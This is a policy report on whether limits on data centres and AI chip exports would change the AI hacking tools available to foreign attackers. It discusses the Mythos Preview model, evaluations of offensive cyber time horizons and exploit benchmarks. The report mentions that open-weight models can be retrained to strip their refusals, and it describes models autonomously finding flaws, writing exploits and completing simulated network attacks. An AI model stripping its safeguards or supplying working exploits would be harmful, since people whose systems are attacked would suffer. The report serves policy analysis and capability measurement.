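# Whether national limits on computing power change the AI capabilities available to foreign hackers

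## The question and the background it needs

National limits on computing power are rules that restrict building AI data centres inside a country or selling AI chips to buyers outside it. The United States began barring sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations in October 2022. In July 2026 New York became the first state to pause new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 17 November a group of sitting and newly elected House Democrats called for a national pause, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Most of the argument over data centres is about electricity bills, water and jobs, but part of it is about security, and whether a country that limits its own computing power would make foreign state and criminal hackers stronger or weaker in their use of AI, or change what they can do at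 all.

That question became pressing in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American AI developer, gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain several together without human help. The partners use it to fix such flaws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could use the same kind of model to write exploits for the same flaws, meaning code or input that uses a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not intend. In June an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away, as Regan reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (2026).

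### The rival claims

The fullest case that a pause helps foreign hackers comes from Donald Kimball of the Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank. Kimball (2026), in *New AI Model Shows How a Data Center Moratorium Puts Every American*, an essay on the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's website, starts from flaws in the software of hospitals, banks and supply chains, some unnoticed for decades. AI did not create these flaws, as Kimball stressed in a shorter piece, *AI Model 'Mythos' Demonstrates Futility of Data Center Moratorium*. But AI can now find them, and whoever has the best model is likely to find them first, so a defender with the best model could patch them before an attacker exploits them. The best models need data centres, and a pause at home would not stop AI development abroad. Kimball argues that if the United States had adopted a moratorium ten years ago, Mythos might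 not have been American, and hostile actors might have found the flaws that American companies are now patching. Kimball adds that even if the country shut down all its data centres, Chinese models could still take a hospital network hostage.

Politicians make the case more briefly. "A data center moratorium simply means China is going to move quicker," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said in an interview that appears in Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*. He was talking about the pace of AI in general and did not mention hacking tools. Senator John Fetterman said of New York's pause, "China wins" (Bennett, *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings US could lose ground*, 2026), and President Trump wrote that China "could not be happier" with the movement against data centers (The Inquirer, 2026). Anthropic states the worry about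 who builds powerful AI first most sharply. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built a model at the level of Mythos Preview before an American one did, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it and could have pushed further into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic's argument was for tighter export controls, which would also hold back its Chinese competitors, and did not address construction limits.

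Supporters of a pause see the AI race itself as the danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a national moratorium bill in March 2026. Their press release, Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), says the bill would slow AI development so that democracy can catch up, and end the global race to be first with an AI that destroys jobs or the planet. The strongest version of the argument starts from the claim that no company or government wants to slow down while it expects its rivals to speed up. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said that they would favour slowing down if others did too. American firms design the most capable chips, so supporters argue that the United States can stop building at home while withholding chips from countries without comparable safeguards,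 which would leave nobody to race against. Sanders also wants an agreement with Beijing. In a May statement, Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he called for progress towards a treaty to ban superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human.

Sanders's reasons for a moratorium, given in *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders), include environmental damage, lost jobs and the loss of human control, but not hackers. The argument that a slower AI race would weaken foreign attackers comes from a separate debate. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). They wrote that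 every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). In *America First*, the Substack writer mtslive questioned whether slowing down alone would be such a disadvantage. If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, then slowing American progress would also slow Chinese progress, even without a treaty. mtslive calls this speculation without much empirical grounding.

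Another view is that a pause would change little for anyone abroad. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, writing in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, expects companies to build in friendlier jurisdictions. People therefore disagree about whether a pause would strengthen foreign adversaries, barely affect them, or slow them down.

### Compute and models

Compute is computing power for training or running AI models. A start-up that rents a thousand AI chips from a cloud company for a month is buying compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) counts compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and explains why governments try to control it first. Chips are physical objects that officials can find, count and keep from particular buyers, and only a handful of firms can make the best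 ones. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and hard to recall. A government can therefore control the chips used to train a model far more easily than the model itself.

Training makes a model, and inference is running it. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on a vast amount of data, and an engineer who has it search a browser's code for flaws is using inference. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference uses most of the world's AI compute because people ask for so many answers. The distinction matters because a hacker who gets hold of a finished model needs only enough compute to run it.

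How a hacker could get an AI model depends on how its developer releases it. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or a licensed host, so the developer can refuse a request or cut off a customer. Mythos Preview is an extreme example, because Anthropic chose who could use it at all. An open-weight model, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users of open-weight models can easily disable external safeguards such as content filters, and that advanced open-weight models trail frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) by only several months. Bad actors can also retrain an open-weight model on harmful examples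 to remove the refusals its developer trained into it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Chips differ in power, so analysts convert counts of them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the compute of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and a chip with twice the H100's computing performance counts as two. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, the research group Epoch AI uses the unit to estimate how much compute each leading developer can use. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total at more than 15 million H100e. A data centre with 150,000 H100e would therefore have held at most about one per cent of that total.

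### Limits at home and controls on exports

A construction limit stops, pauses or caps the building or upgrading of data centres inside a country. An export control bans the sale of chips or other technology to named countries or users, or requires a licence for it. The two affect different people, though they are often discussed as one policy of "restricting compute".

A construction limit in the United States mainly restricts American cloud companies and the AI developers that depend on them. It doesn't take chips away from foreign laboratories, so it can affect foreign hackers only indirectly. American developers may produce weaker models, or produce them later, leaving less for anyone abroad to copy, rent or steal. Chips that can't be installed in the United States may also go to other countries, an effect known as displacement, and foreign developers may use some of them.

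An export control instead limits the compute that foreign developers can buy, without reducing what American developers have. According to Sastry and colleagues, the October 2022 rules prohibited sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and placed strict controls on the equipment China would need to make its own.

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, published as Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, restricts data center construction in one section and chip exports in another. The sponsors' promise to stop a global race depends on the export section. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #71*, that section would amount to a temporary ban on all American AI chip exports, since no country now meets the bill's conditions. Warner and Kimball object to the construction section, so the two sides are often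 arguing about different parts of the bill. New York's pause covers only construction.

### Who the foreign attackers are

"Foreign hackers" covers groups with very different needs. What matters here is how much of an AI capability each can produce for itself.

China can train leading models, and Anthropic considers it the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories trying to build the most advanced ones. The Chinese army already buys commercial Chinese AI systems for uses that include offensive cyber operations. Restricting China's computing power can therefore change the AI capabilities available to its state hackers by changing which models Chinese developers can train.

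Russia, Iran and North Korea have strong hackers but no frontier AI developer, so they have to get their best models from elsewhere. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter gives a recent example of this kind of hacking skill, one of the largest in a wave of attacks on the AI industry's own software, which Google's threat analysts attributed to hackers linked to North Korea. Kimball writes that the actors most likely to attack the United States are those with the best AI outside it, and names China, Russia and Iran as the leading sources of attacks. This fits China, but it fits Russia and Iran only to the extent that they can get access to other countries' models.

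Criminal groups have no state budget and do not train frontier models. They rent access to a model or download one. Their motive is usually money. In the same wave of attacks, hackers stole data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, and put it up for auction. Mercor reportedly paid a ransom. Open-weight models are the obvious source for these groups because, as Anthropic points out, any state or non-state actor can use such a model for malicious purposes once someone has removed its safeguards. Export controls can therefore affect criminals who never try to buy a restricted chip, since a control that slows a Chinese laboratory may delay the open-weight model that a ransomware gang would have downloaded.

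### From a restriction to an attack

Purser describes a data centre moratorium as "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities". For hackers abroad the path is longer:

1. **Restriction.** A government limits construction or exports, and companies comply, move or evade.
2. **Compute.** Some developers end up with less compute than they would have had. Others may end up with more.
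3. **Capability.** Less compute yields models that are weaker at finding and exploiting flaws, or that arrive later.
4. **Transfer abroad.** The change reaches foreign attackers through open-weight models, hosted access, distillation, foreign training or smuggled chips.
5. **Use in attacks.** Attackers actually use the models in question, and the models make a difference to what they achieve.
6. **Effect after defence.** Defenders use AI too, and the same restriction may cost them tools or give them time.

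If the same company uses every blocked chip elsewhere, the restriction fails at the second link and has no effect on the later ones. A restriction that works at the first three links can still fail at the fourth if foreign developers do not depend on American models. Delaying attackers also does little good if defenders lose more than attackers do.

### Compared with what?

The effect of a restriction is the difference between the AI capabilities foreign hackers have with it and those they would have had at the same date without it. Kimball's remark that Chinese models could attack an America with no AI at all is true, but it describes only the capabilities hackers would have under a restriction. The tools hackers had during a pause could be dangerous and still be either worse or better than the ones they would have had without it. Growth in foreign hackers' capabilities in the year after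 a pause began would prove nothing about its effect, since they would very likely have grown stronger anyway.

A little arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose a construction limit delays American frontier models by $d$ months. Let $s$ be the share of that delay, between 0 and 1, that passes on to the best models foreign attackers can use, because those models draw on American ones. Let $x$ be the number of months foreign developers gain, for instance from displaced chips. Attackers then reach a given capability later by

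$$\Delta = s\,d - x$$

months, and the American lead over them changes by $\Delta - d$.

Suppose a pause delays American models by six months, a figure chosen only for illustration. If foreign models depend wholly on American ones and no chips leak ($s = 1$, $x = 0$), attackers also wait six months longer and the American lead is unchanged. This is mtslive's scenario. If foreign progress is independent ($s = 0$, $x = 0$), attackers have what they would have had anyway, but the American lead shrinks by six months. This is close to Kimball's picture, and it shows how a pause can "do nothing" to AI abroad and still give adversaries an advantage. If foreign developers also gain two months from displaced chips ($s = 0$, $x = 2$), attackers get their tools two months early, and Warner is right that China moves quicker.

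In an intermediate case, with $s = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, attackers wait two months longer than they would have, and the American lead shrinks by four months. Supporters could correctly say that the pause had slowed foreign hackers, and opponents that it had reduced the American lead. Which effect matters more depends on what defenders do with the models and the time they have. The values of $d$, $s$ and $x$ are empirical questions. mtslive asks for a measurement of the proportion of any given release by a non-American laboratory that derives from the public capabilities of American models, which is close to $s$.

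## What a limit on data centres does to computing power at home and abroad

New York's pause has probably had little effect on how many AI chips are running or where. The national bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would stop almost all growth in American compute, and its export clause would largely determine how much of the blocked compute went to other countries instead.

### New York and Maine

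Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It pauses state environmental permits for one year for new data centres that "consume or can consume" 50 megawatts or more, according to the law firm Linklaters. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the world's 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) needed a little over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, or roughly 1,500 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, a 50-megawatt site would hold about 75,000 H100e, or half a per cent of the world total. A site built today would hold more because newer chips do more work per watt.

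The order leaves many data centres unaffected. Quartz (2026) reported that projects with all their permits could go ahead, while those still waiting for one went on hold. The order also exempts smaller facilities that serve hospitals, universities or the back offices of financial firms. Izaguirre (2026) also noted, in the Associated Press report *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*, that the state had not been a destination for the biggest hyperscale sites.

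The state legislature had already passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act (S10642), on 4 June 2026. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to a summary for developers, Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The act would bar the state's environment department for one year from issuing any permit or other approval to a data centre of 20 megawatts or more. Legislators cut the pause from an original three years, according to the Rockefeller Institute, a policy research body in Albany. The New York State Senate's text of the act exempts renewals and modifications of existing permits, sites where construction has begun by the day the act takes effect, and research facilities that public institutions control.

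Hochul had not signed S10642 by the start of December, when it was still on its way to the governor's desk, according to Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. On the day of the order, Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban* reported that Hochul had signed the bill. The article appears to confuse the bill with the order, because its headline gives the order's threshold of 50 megawatts, not the bill's. Izaguirre reported that Hochul chose an order because the governor's office found the legislation complex and thought it needed more work. Hochul's staff gave speed as the reason and said that talks with the legislature would continue, according to Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026). In September, with the bill still waiting, Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills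 awaiting Hochul*, noted that the governor often leaves contested bills until late in the year. The bill is easy to lose track of because the Assembly's version, A11560, replaced S10642 on the day of the vote (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*).

Signing the bill in December 2026 would still move the end of the pause from July to December 2027, because the bill's year starts when it becomes law, and would extend the pause to sites between 20 and 50 megawatts. Some of the bill's other rules are permanent. Data centres with a peak load of five megawatts or more would have to get a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, rising to 90 per cent from 2040, and large new ones would have to pay for benefits to the communities around them. These costs could send developers to other states long after the pause ends.

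Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium before New York's did. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the 18-month moratorium in April 2026 (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*). She objected that it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. By July, proposals in at least a dozen other states had made little progress. Local governments have been more willing to act, and Linklaters counted more than 100 local moratoriums.

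### The national bill

S.4214, Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, has a much wider reach. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has hardware typical of AI work, meaning either at least 20 kilowatts of power to a single server rack or liquid cooling that reaches individual components. Neighbouring sites under common control count as one, so a company could not get under the 20-megawatt threshold by splitting a large campus into 15-megawatt buildings.

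From the day of enactment, construction or upgrading of these sites "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" means builders would have to stop work on half-finished data centres, which New York's bill would let them complete.

The ban on upgrades closes an even larger gap, because a company can add compute without adding a building by replacing old chips with better ones. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives an idea of how fast chips improve. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them than in the quarter before, but their total compute doubled, to two million H100e. A limit that covers only new buildings would let operators install such chips wherever they already have the power and cooling. The Sanders bill would not allow this, but it does not define "upgrading", so an operator could not tell from the text whether replacing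 a failed chip with a newer model would break the law.

The bill sets no end date for the moratorium. It would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, made the government review AI products before release, shared AI's economic gains with workers, and kept future data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A future Congress could repeal it at any time, but a company deciding whether to wait or build abroad would have to plan for a long halt.

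Section 4 would require the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit the export of chips, and of computers, networking equipment and storage systems that contain them, to any country without laws comparable to those that the bill demands of the United States. The prohibition covers only hardware for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI models at scale, so exports of chips for phones and cars could continue. It also covers reexports, which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user within a country. Reexports matter because factories in Taiwan make most of the best American-designed chips, and many of those chips reach data centres in Asia without passing through the United States. There is no exemption for allies or for American companies' own sites abroad. To import this hardware during the moratorium, other countries would need the kind of laws that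 the United States had not yet passed.

Neither chamber had acted on the bill by the end of August 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Senate version without cosponsors on 25 March, and it went to the Commerce Committee the same day. An identical House bill, H.R. 9442, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Foreign Affairs Committee in June. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it before ending in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

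### Stock and flow

A construction limit reduces the compute that companies can add, but not the compute already running. The day after S.4214 took effect, every American AI developer would have as much compute as the day before and could go on training models and serving customers. Most state proposals work the same way. The Rockefeller Institute found one exception, a Wisconsin proposal that would prohibit existing data centres from operating.

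A limit that spares the stock might seem mild, but the flow is now so large that it isn't. The compute in the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means that it doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Growth was faster still in 2023, at about six times a year, and there are signs of a further slowdown, though too faint to be statistically significant. If the nine-month doubling continues, the total stock grows at about the same rate. Setting today's stock at 100 units, the stock in twelve months is

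$$100 \times 2^{12/9} \approx 252,$$

leaving aside chips that wear out. About 60 per cent of the compute that will be running a year from now does not exist yet.

Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Without a limit, and if new chips kept going to the two countries in those proportions, the American stock would grow from 72 units to 181 in a year, and the Chinese stock from 10 to 25. If a complete halt held the American stock at 72, and none of the blocked chips went to China, the United States would still have nearly three times as much compute as China after a year, down from about seven times. China would take about 26 months to catch up if its stock grew as fast as the world's, but American export controls are meant to prevent that.

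Counting in H100e probably understates the effect of a ban on upgrades, because new chips have improved faster at running models than at raw calculation. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. An American company limited to its old chips would therefore fall further behind in the number of agents it could run, whether to attack software or to repair it, than in H100e.

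### What a limit actually stops

Law is only one of the things that can hold up a data centre. The compute that a country adds in a year is roughly the smallest of three amounts:

$$\text{additions} = \min(\text{chips it can buy},\ \text{sites it can power},\ \text{sites it permits}).$$

A limit on data centres reduces the computing power added only if it is more restrictive than existing shortages. Developers already wait for grid connections and equipment such as transformers, and demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so a mild limit may cause no further delay.

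New York shows how far plans can exceed the available power. In 2022, six large projects with a total demand of about one gigawatt were waiting to connect to the state's grid. By the end of 2025 there were 48, needing about 12 gigawatts. At 1,500 H100e per megawatt, 12 gigawatts could power 18 million H100e, more than the whole world had in January 2026. Companies will never build all 48 projects. If the grid could connect one of the 12 gigawatts during the year of the pause (an illustrative figure), the order would block at most one gigawatt, because the other 11 would have had to wait anyway. It might block less, since a missing permit delays a project only if everything else is ready.

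S.4214, by contrast, would have an effect from the first day, because it would stop half-built sites that already have their power and chips.

### Where blocked chips would go

If New York turns a project away, the company can build it in another state, such as Ohio or Texas. It can then run the same chips for the same customers, perhaps some months later because it has to join another queue for power, and nobody abroad gains or loses much. A few state limits therefore hardly affect total American computing power. Companies moving projects abroad becomes a serious possibility only if there is a national limit, or so many state and local limits that companies run out of places to build in the United States.

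The best-known case of data centre development moving across a border is Singapore's. Its government stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much of the island's electricity, and resumed in 2022 under stricter conditions. Developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, which had cheaper land and more spare power. By 2025 Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data centre country, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

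Singapore's case shows that companies will build across a border when a government blocks them. It is weaker evidence that the pause caused Malaysia's boom, because much of the growth came after the pause ended. The hardware site Notebookcheck reported that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, in the first four months of 2025, 32 per cent more than in all of 2024. By then Singapore had been approving data centres again for three years, and worldwide demand for AI is the more likely cause. Singapore is also one city, and a neighbour could absorb the data centres it turned away, whereas an American halt would displace more compute than all other countries now install.

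The Gulf is the other obvious destination. CSIS lists Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates among the countries whose AI ambitions depended on getting more compute. War has made the region riskier. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Gulf, would probably not derail the worldwide growth of compute but could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

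A company that moves its chips abroad still controls them. At the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. If one of them put chips blocked by a limit at home into its own data centre in Johor or Abu Dhabi, American developers could still train on them. Chinese developers would benefit only if they rented the chips or diverted them, and both happen. Chinese engineers have carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and rented servers with Nvidia chips there, according to *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an OECD entry in a database of AI incidents. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, with restrictions on how they use it and checks against sanctions lists. Smugglers also bring chips into China through Malaysia.

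### An example with 100 chips

No one has measured how much an American limit would displace, but an example can show which numbers matter. Take 100 units of new AI compute. On past shares, 72 would go to the United States, 10 to China and 18 to everyone else. Now make three assumptions, none of which comes from data:

- A construction limit blocks half of the American units, or 36.
- Owners resell 80 per cent of the blocked units abroad, which is 28.8. Manufacturers never make the rest, or the chips sit in storage.
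- A tenth of the units that go abroad end up serving Chinese users, through rental or diversion.

Chinese users then gain

$$36 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \approx 2.9$$

units on top of the 10 they would have had, a rise of 29 per cent. S.4214 without its export clause would block nearly all 72 units, and the same assumptions would then give Chinese users 5.8 extra units, or 58 per cent more.

The 80 per cent resale figure is probably too high, at least for the first year. Countries other than the United States and China would need enough powered sites for 46.8 units, 2.6 times the 18 they had planned for. If they could fit only 50 per cent more than planned, they would take nine extra units, and Chinese users would get 0.9 of a unit, a rise of 9 per cent. The assumption that a tenth of the extra units would serve Chinese users could be too low. If the share were a quarter, with 80 per cent resold,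 Chinese users would gain 7.2 units, a rise of 72 per cent.

These percentages apply to new chips. China's total compute would change by a smaller percentage because it also includes the chips China already had. The table below applies the original assumptions over one year, starting from a world stock of 100 units that would grow to 252 without restrictions. The last row adds section 4 of the bill, which would cut off China's supply of American chips, and assumes that those chips provide half of China's new compute.

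| After one year | Compute in the United States | Compute serving Chinese users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 181 | 25 | 7.2 |
| Half of new American units blocked, 80% resold abroad | 127 | 30 | 4.3 |
| Half of new American units blocked, section 4 in force | 127 | 18 | 7.2 |

At the nine-month doubling rate, a construction limit alone would leave the United States about 4.7 months behind where it would otherwise have been at the end of the year, and Chinese users about two months ahead. These are months of compute rather than of hacking ability, but they correspond to the $d$ and $x$ of the earlier arithmetic. Even if no displaced chips reached Chinese users, the ratio would fall from 7.2 to 5. If China gained ground, as opponents of a pause warn, it would be mostly because the United States slowed down and less because China sped up.

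The American loss shrinks if the owners keep their chips. American companies would end the year only about one month behind if, instead of reselling the 80 per cent, they moved them to their own sites abroad and kept nine tenths for their own use. Because companies could get around the limit so easily, it would do little to slow American models, and Chinese users would still rent or divert the remaining tenth.

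### What the export clause would change

Section 4 would block both routes. An American company could not sell its surplus chips to a data centre in Malaysia or ship them to one it owns there. Nearly all of the compute that the construction section stopped would go unused, and manufacturers would presumably make fewer chips. China would also lose whatever it had been buying from American designers. In the table's last row, both countries end the year about 4.7 months behind where they would have been, and the ratio between them stays at 7.2. The ratio stays the same because the table assumes that each country loses half of its new compute. If China made 80 per cent of its new compute at home, it would lose only a fifth, and the United States would lose ground to China even with section 4 in force.

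Smuggling would weaken the clause. In the example with 100 units, section 4 takes five units from China. To replace them, smugglers would have to bring in about 14 per cent of the 36 blocked American units, and the many idle chips would give them both the supply and the motive. The clause covers only hardware, so Chinese developers could also keep renting chips already installed in other countries, although those countries could no longer add American ones.

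In the longer run, a moratorium with no end date would give Chinese suppliers time to catch up and other countries a reason to buy from them. CSIS criticised a much milder American rule, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which capped chip exports to most countries and which the Trump administration later withdrew. It argued that countries cut off from American chips would turn to "an alternate AI stack", meaning other suppliers' chips and software, and to open-source AI, in which China is the most prolific contributor. Section 4 would cut off the allies that the framework had spared. In the short run, those countries would have few alternatives, because China makes far fewer AI chips than American companies do.

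## How far cyber capability depends on computing power

If the United States blocked half of its new AI chips, it would end the year 4.7 months behind in compute on the assumptions above. Some of what makes American models better at hacking does not come from new chips, so they would probably lose less than 4.7 months of hacking ability, though it is hard to estimate how much less.

A model's hacking ability comes from four inputs. The first is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and code. This produces a base model with broad knowledge of how software works. The second is post-training, in which the developer gives the model tasks, checks the results and adjusts the model to make whatever led to success more likely. The third is the compute the finished model uses while it works. The model usually gets further when it can use more tokens to try things out.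 The fourth is better methods, such as improved algorithms and cleaner data, which get more ability out of the same compute.

A construction limit does not restrict better methods directly, but researchers need compute to find them.

### Why hacking suits later training

Later training works best when a computer can check the answer, because a model may need thousands of attempts and people can't mark them all. Hacking tasks are unusually easy to check. Each of the 39 hacking-competition challenges in Cybench contains a hidden string of text, called a flag, which a model has to solve the challenge to find. Software then compares the model's answer with the correct flag (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026). Similarly, a developer can check an exploit by running it against a copy of the vulnerable program.

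*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that hacking agents will develop the way coding agents did. Most of the hacking agents it describes were general models with hacking tools attached. The next step is to train models on hacking itself, in simulated environments that score every attempt.

### How fast hacking ability has grown

Researchers often measure progress by a model's time horizon, using a method developed by the research non-profit METR. They time human experts on a set of tasks, see how often the model succeeds at tasks of each length, and find the length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a three-hour horizon has an even chance at a task that would take an expert three hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this doesn't mean the model can work alone for three hours.

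Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, applied the method to hacking in *Offensive Cybersecurity Time Horizons* (2026). It used 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated the human times. According to *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026), the best models' horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months since 2024. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 3.1 hours.

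The measured horizon depends heavily on how researchers run the test. In June 2025 an earlier version of the study put the best models' horizon at only six minutes (Peters 2025, *Extending Cyber Task Horizons*). That version gave each model a single attempt. Models improved over the following months, but going from six minutes to three hours takes five doublings, far more than the trend predicts for that period. The doubling time barely changed between the versions, from about 5 months to 5.7, so it is the more reliable figure.

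The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar pace using its own tasks and a stricter standard of success four times out of five. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

All these figures assume a fixed budget of tokens, and a larger budget makes a big difference. Lyptus normally allowed two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At a doubling every 5.7 months, that is worth

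$$5.7 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{10.5}{3.1}\right) \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

of progress. The true gain is probably smaller. Lyptus re-ran only the tasks that the model had failed, according to a summary titled *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, so some of the new successes may have come from having a second try.

AISI also tested models on a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Newer models made a larger difference. At a fixed 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

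A hacker using a model that is a few months old can therefore make up some of its gap with newer models by running it longer. An American construction limit would not prevent this.

### GLM-5.3

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3, a model for coding, long tasks and cybersecurity (TechNode, *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark*, 2026). Z.ai says GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of the improvement came from later training. The scores below come from Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*.

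| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws, % of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws, average score) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (exploits that worked, of 869 tasks, 2-hour limit) | 29 | 105 |
| ExploitGym (same tasks, 6-hour limit) | 39 | 130 |

The model's ability to exploit flaws improved far more than its ability to find them. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.2 produced ten more exploits when given three times as long, and 76 more after further training with the limit still at two hours. The further-trained model still trails the best closed models at exploitation, but Z.ai more than doubled its score without using a larger base model. A developer with no new chips could do the same, at least while its base model has room to improve.

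The CyberGym scores are harder to interpret. A computer can count crashes, but few of them may matter to an attacker. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, when people sorted through 759 crashes in the paper that introduced CyberGym, they confirmed only nine zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers).

GLM-5.3's cyber gains may have taken a lot of compute. Z.ai attributes them to having "scaled post-training" in its model card, but has not said how much compute it used. Training on long tasks with many attempts uses a lot. In a hypothetical example, a model that tried 10,000 hacking tasks 100 times each, using a million tokens per attempt, would produce a trillion tokens. For comparison, Zhipu trained the base model of GLM-5, an earlier member of the family, on 27 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026). Someone also has to build the tasks. Z.ai extended its training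 environments to "a much broader range of production workflows", according to its launch post, which Constellation Research quotes.

Z.ai also says that hacking ability grew faster than it expected as it scaled up later training. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a similar suggestion from AISI about American models, that hacking skill may be a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding. If so, a developer short of compute could not protect its progress in hacking just by cutting other work, since part of that progress comes from those general gains.

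### The jump of April 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, far exceeded AISI's trend. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the tests were too easy to measure its horizon accurately. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step network attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system.

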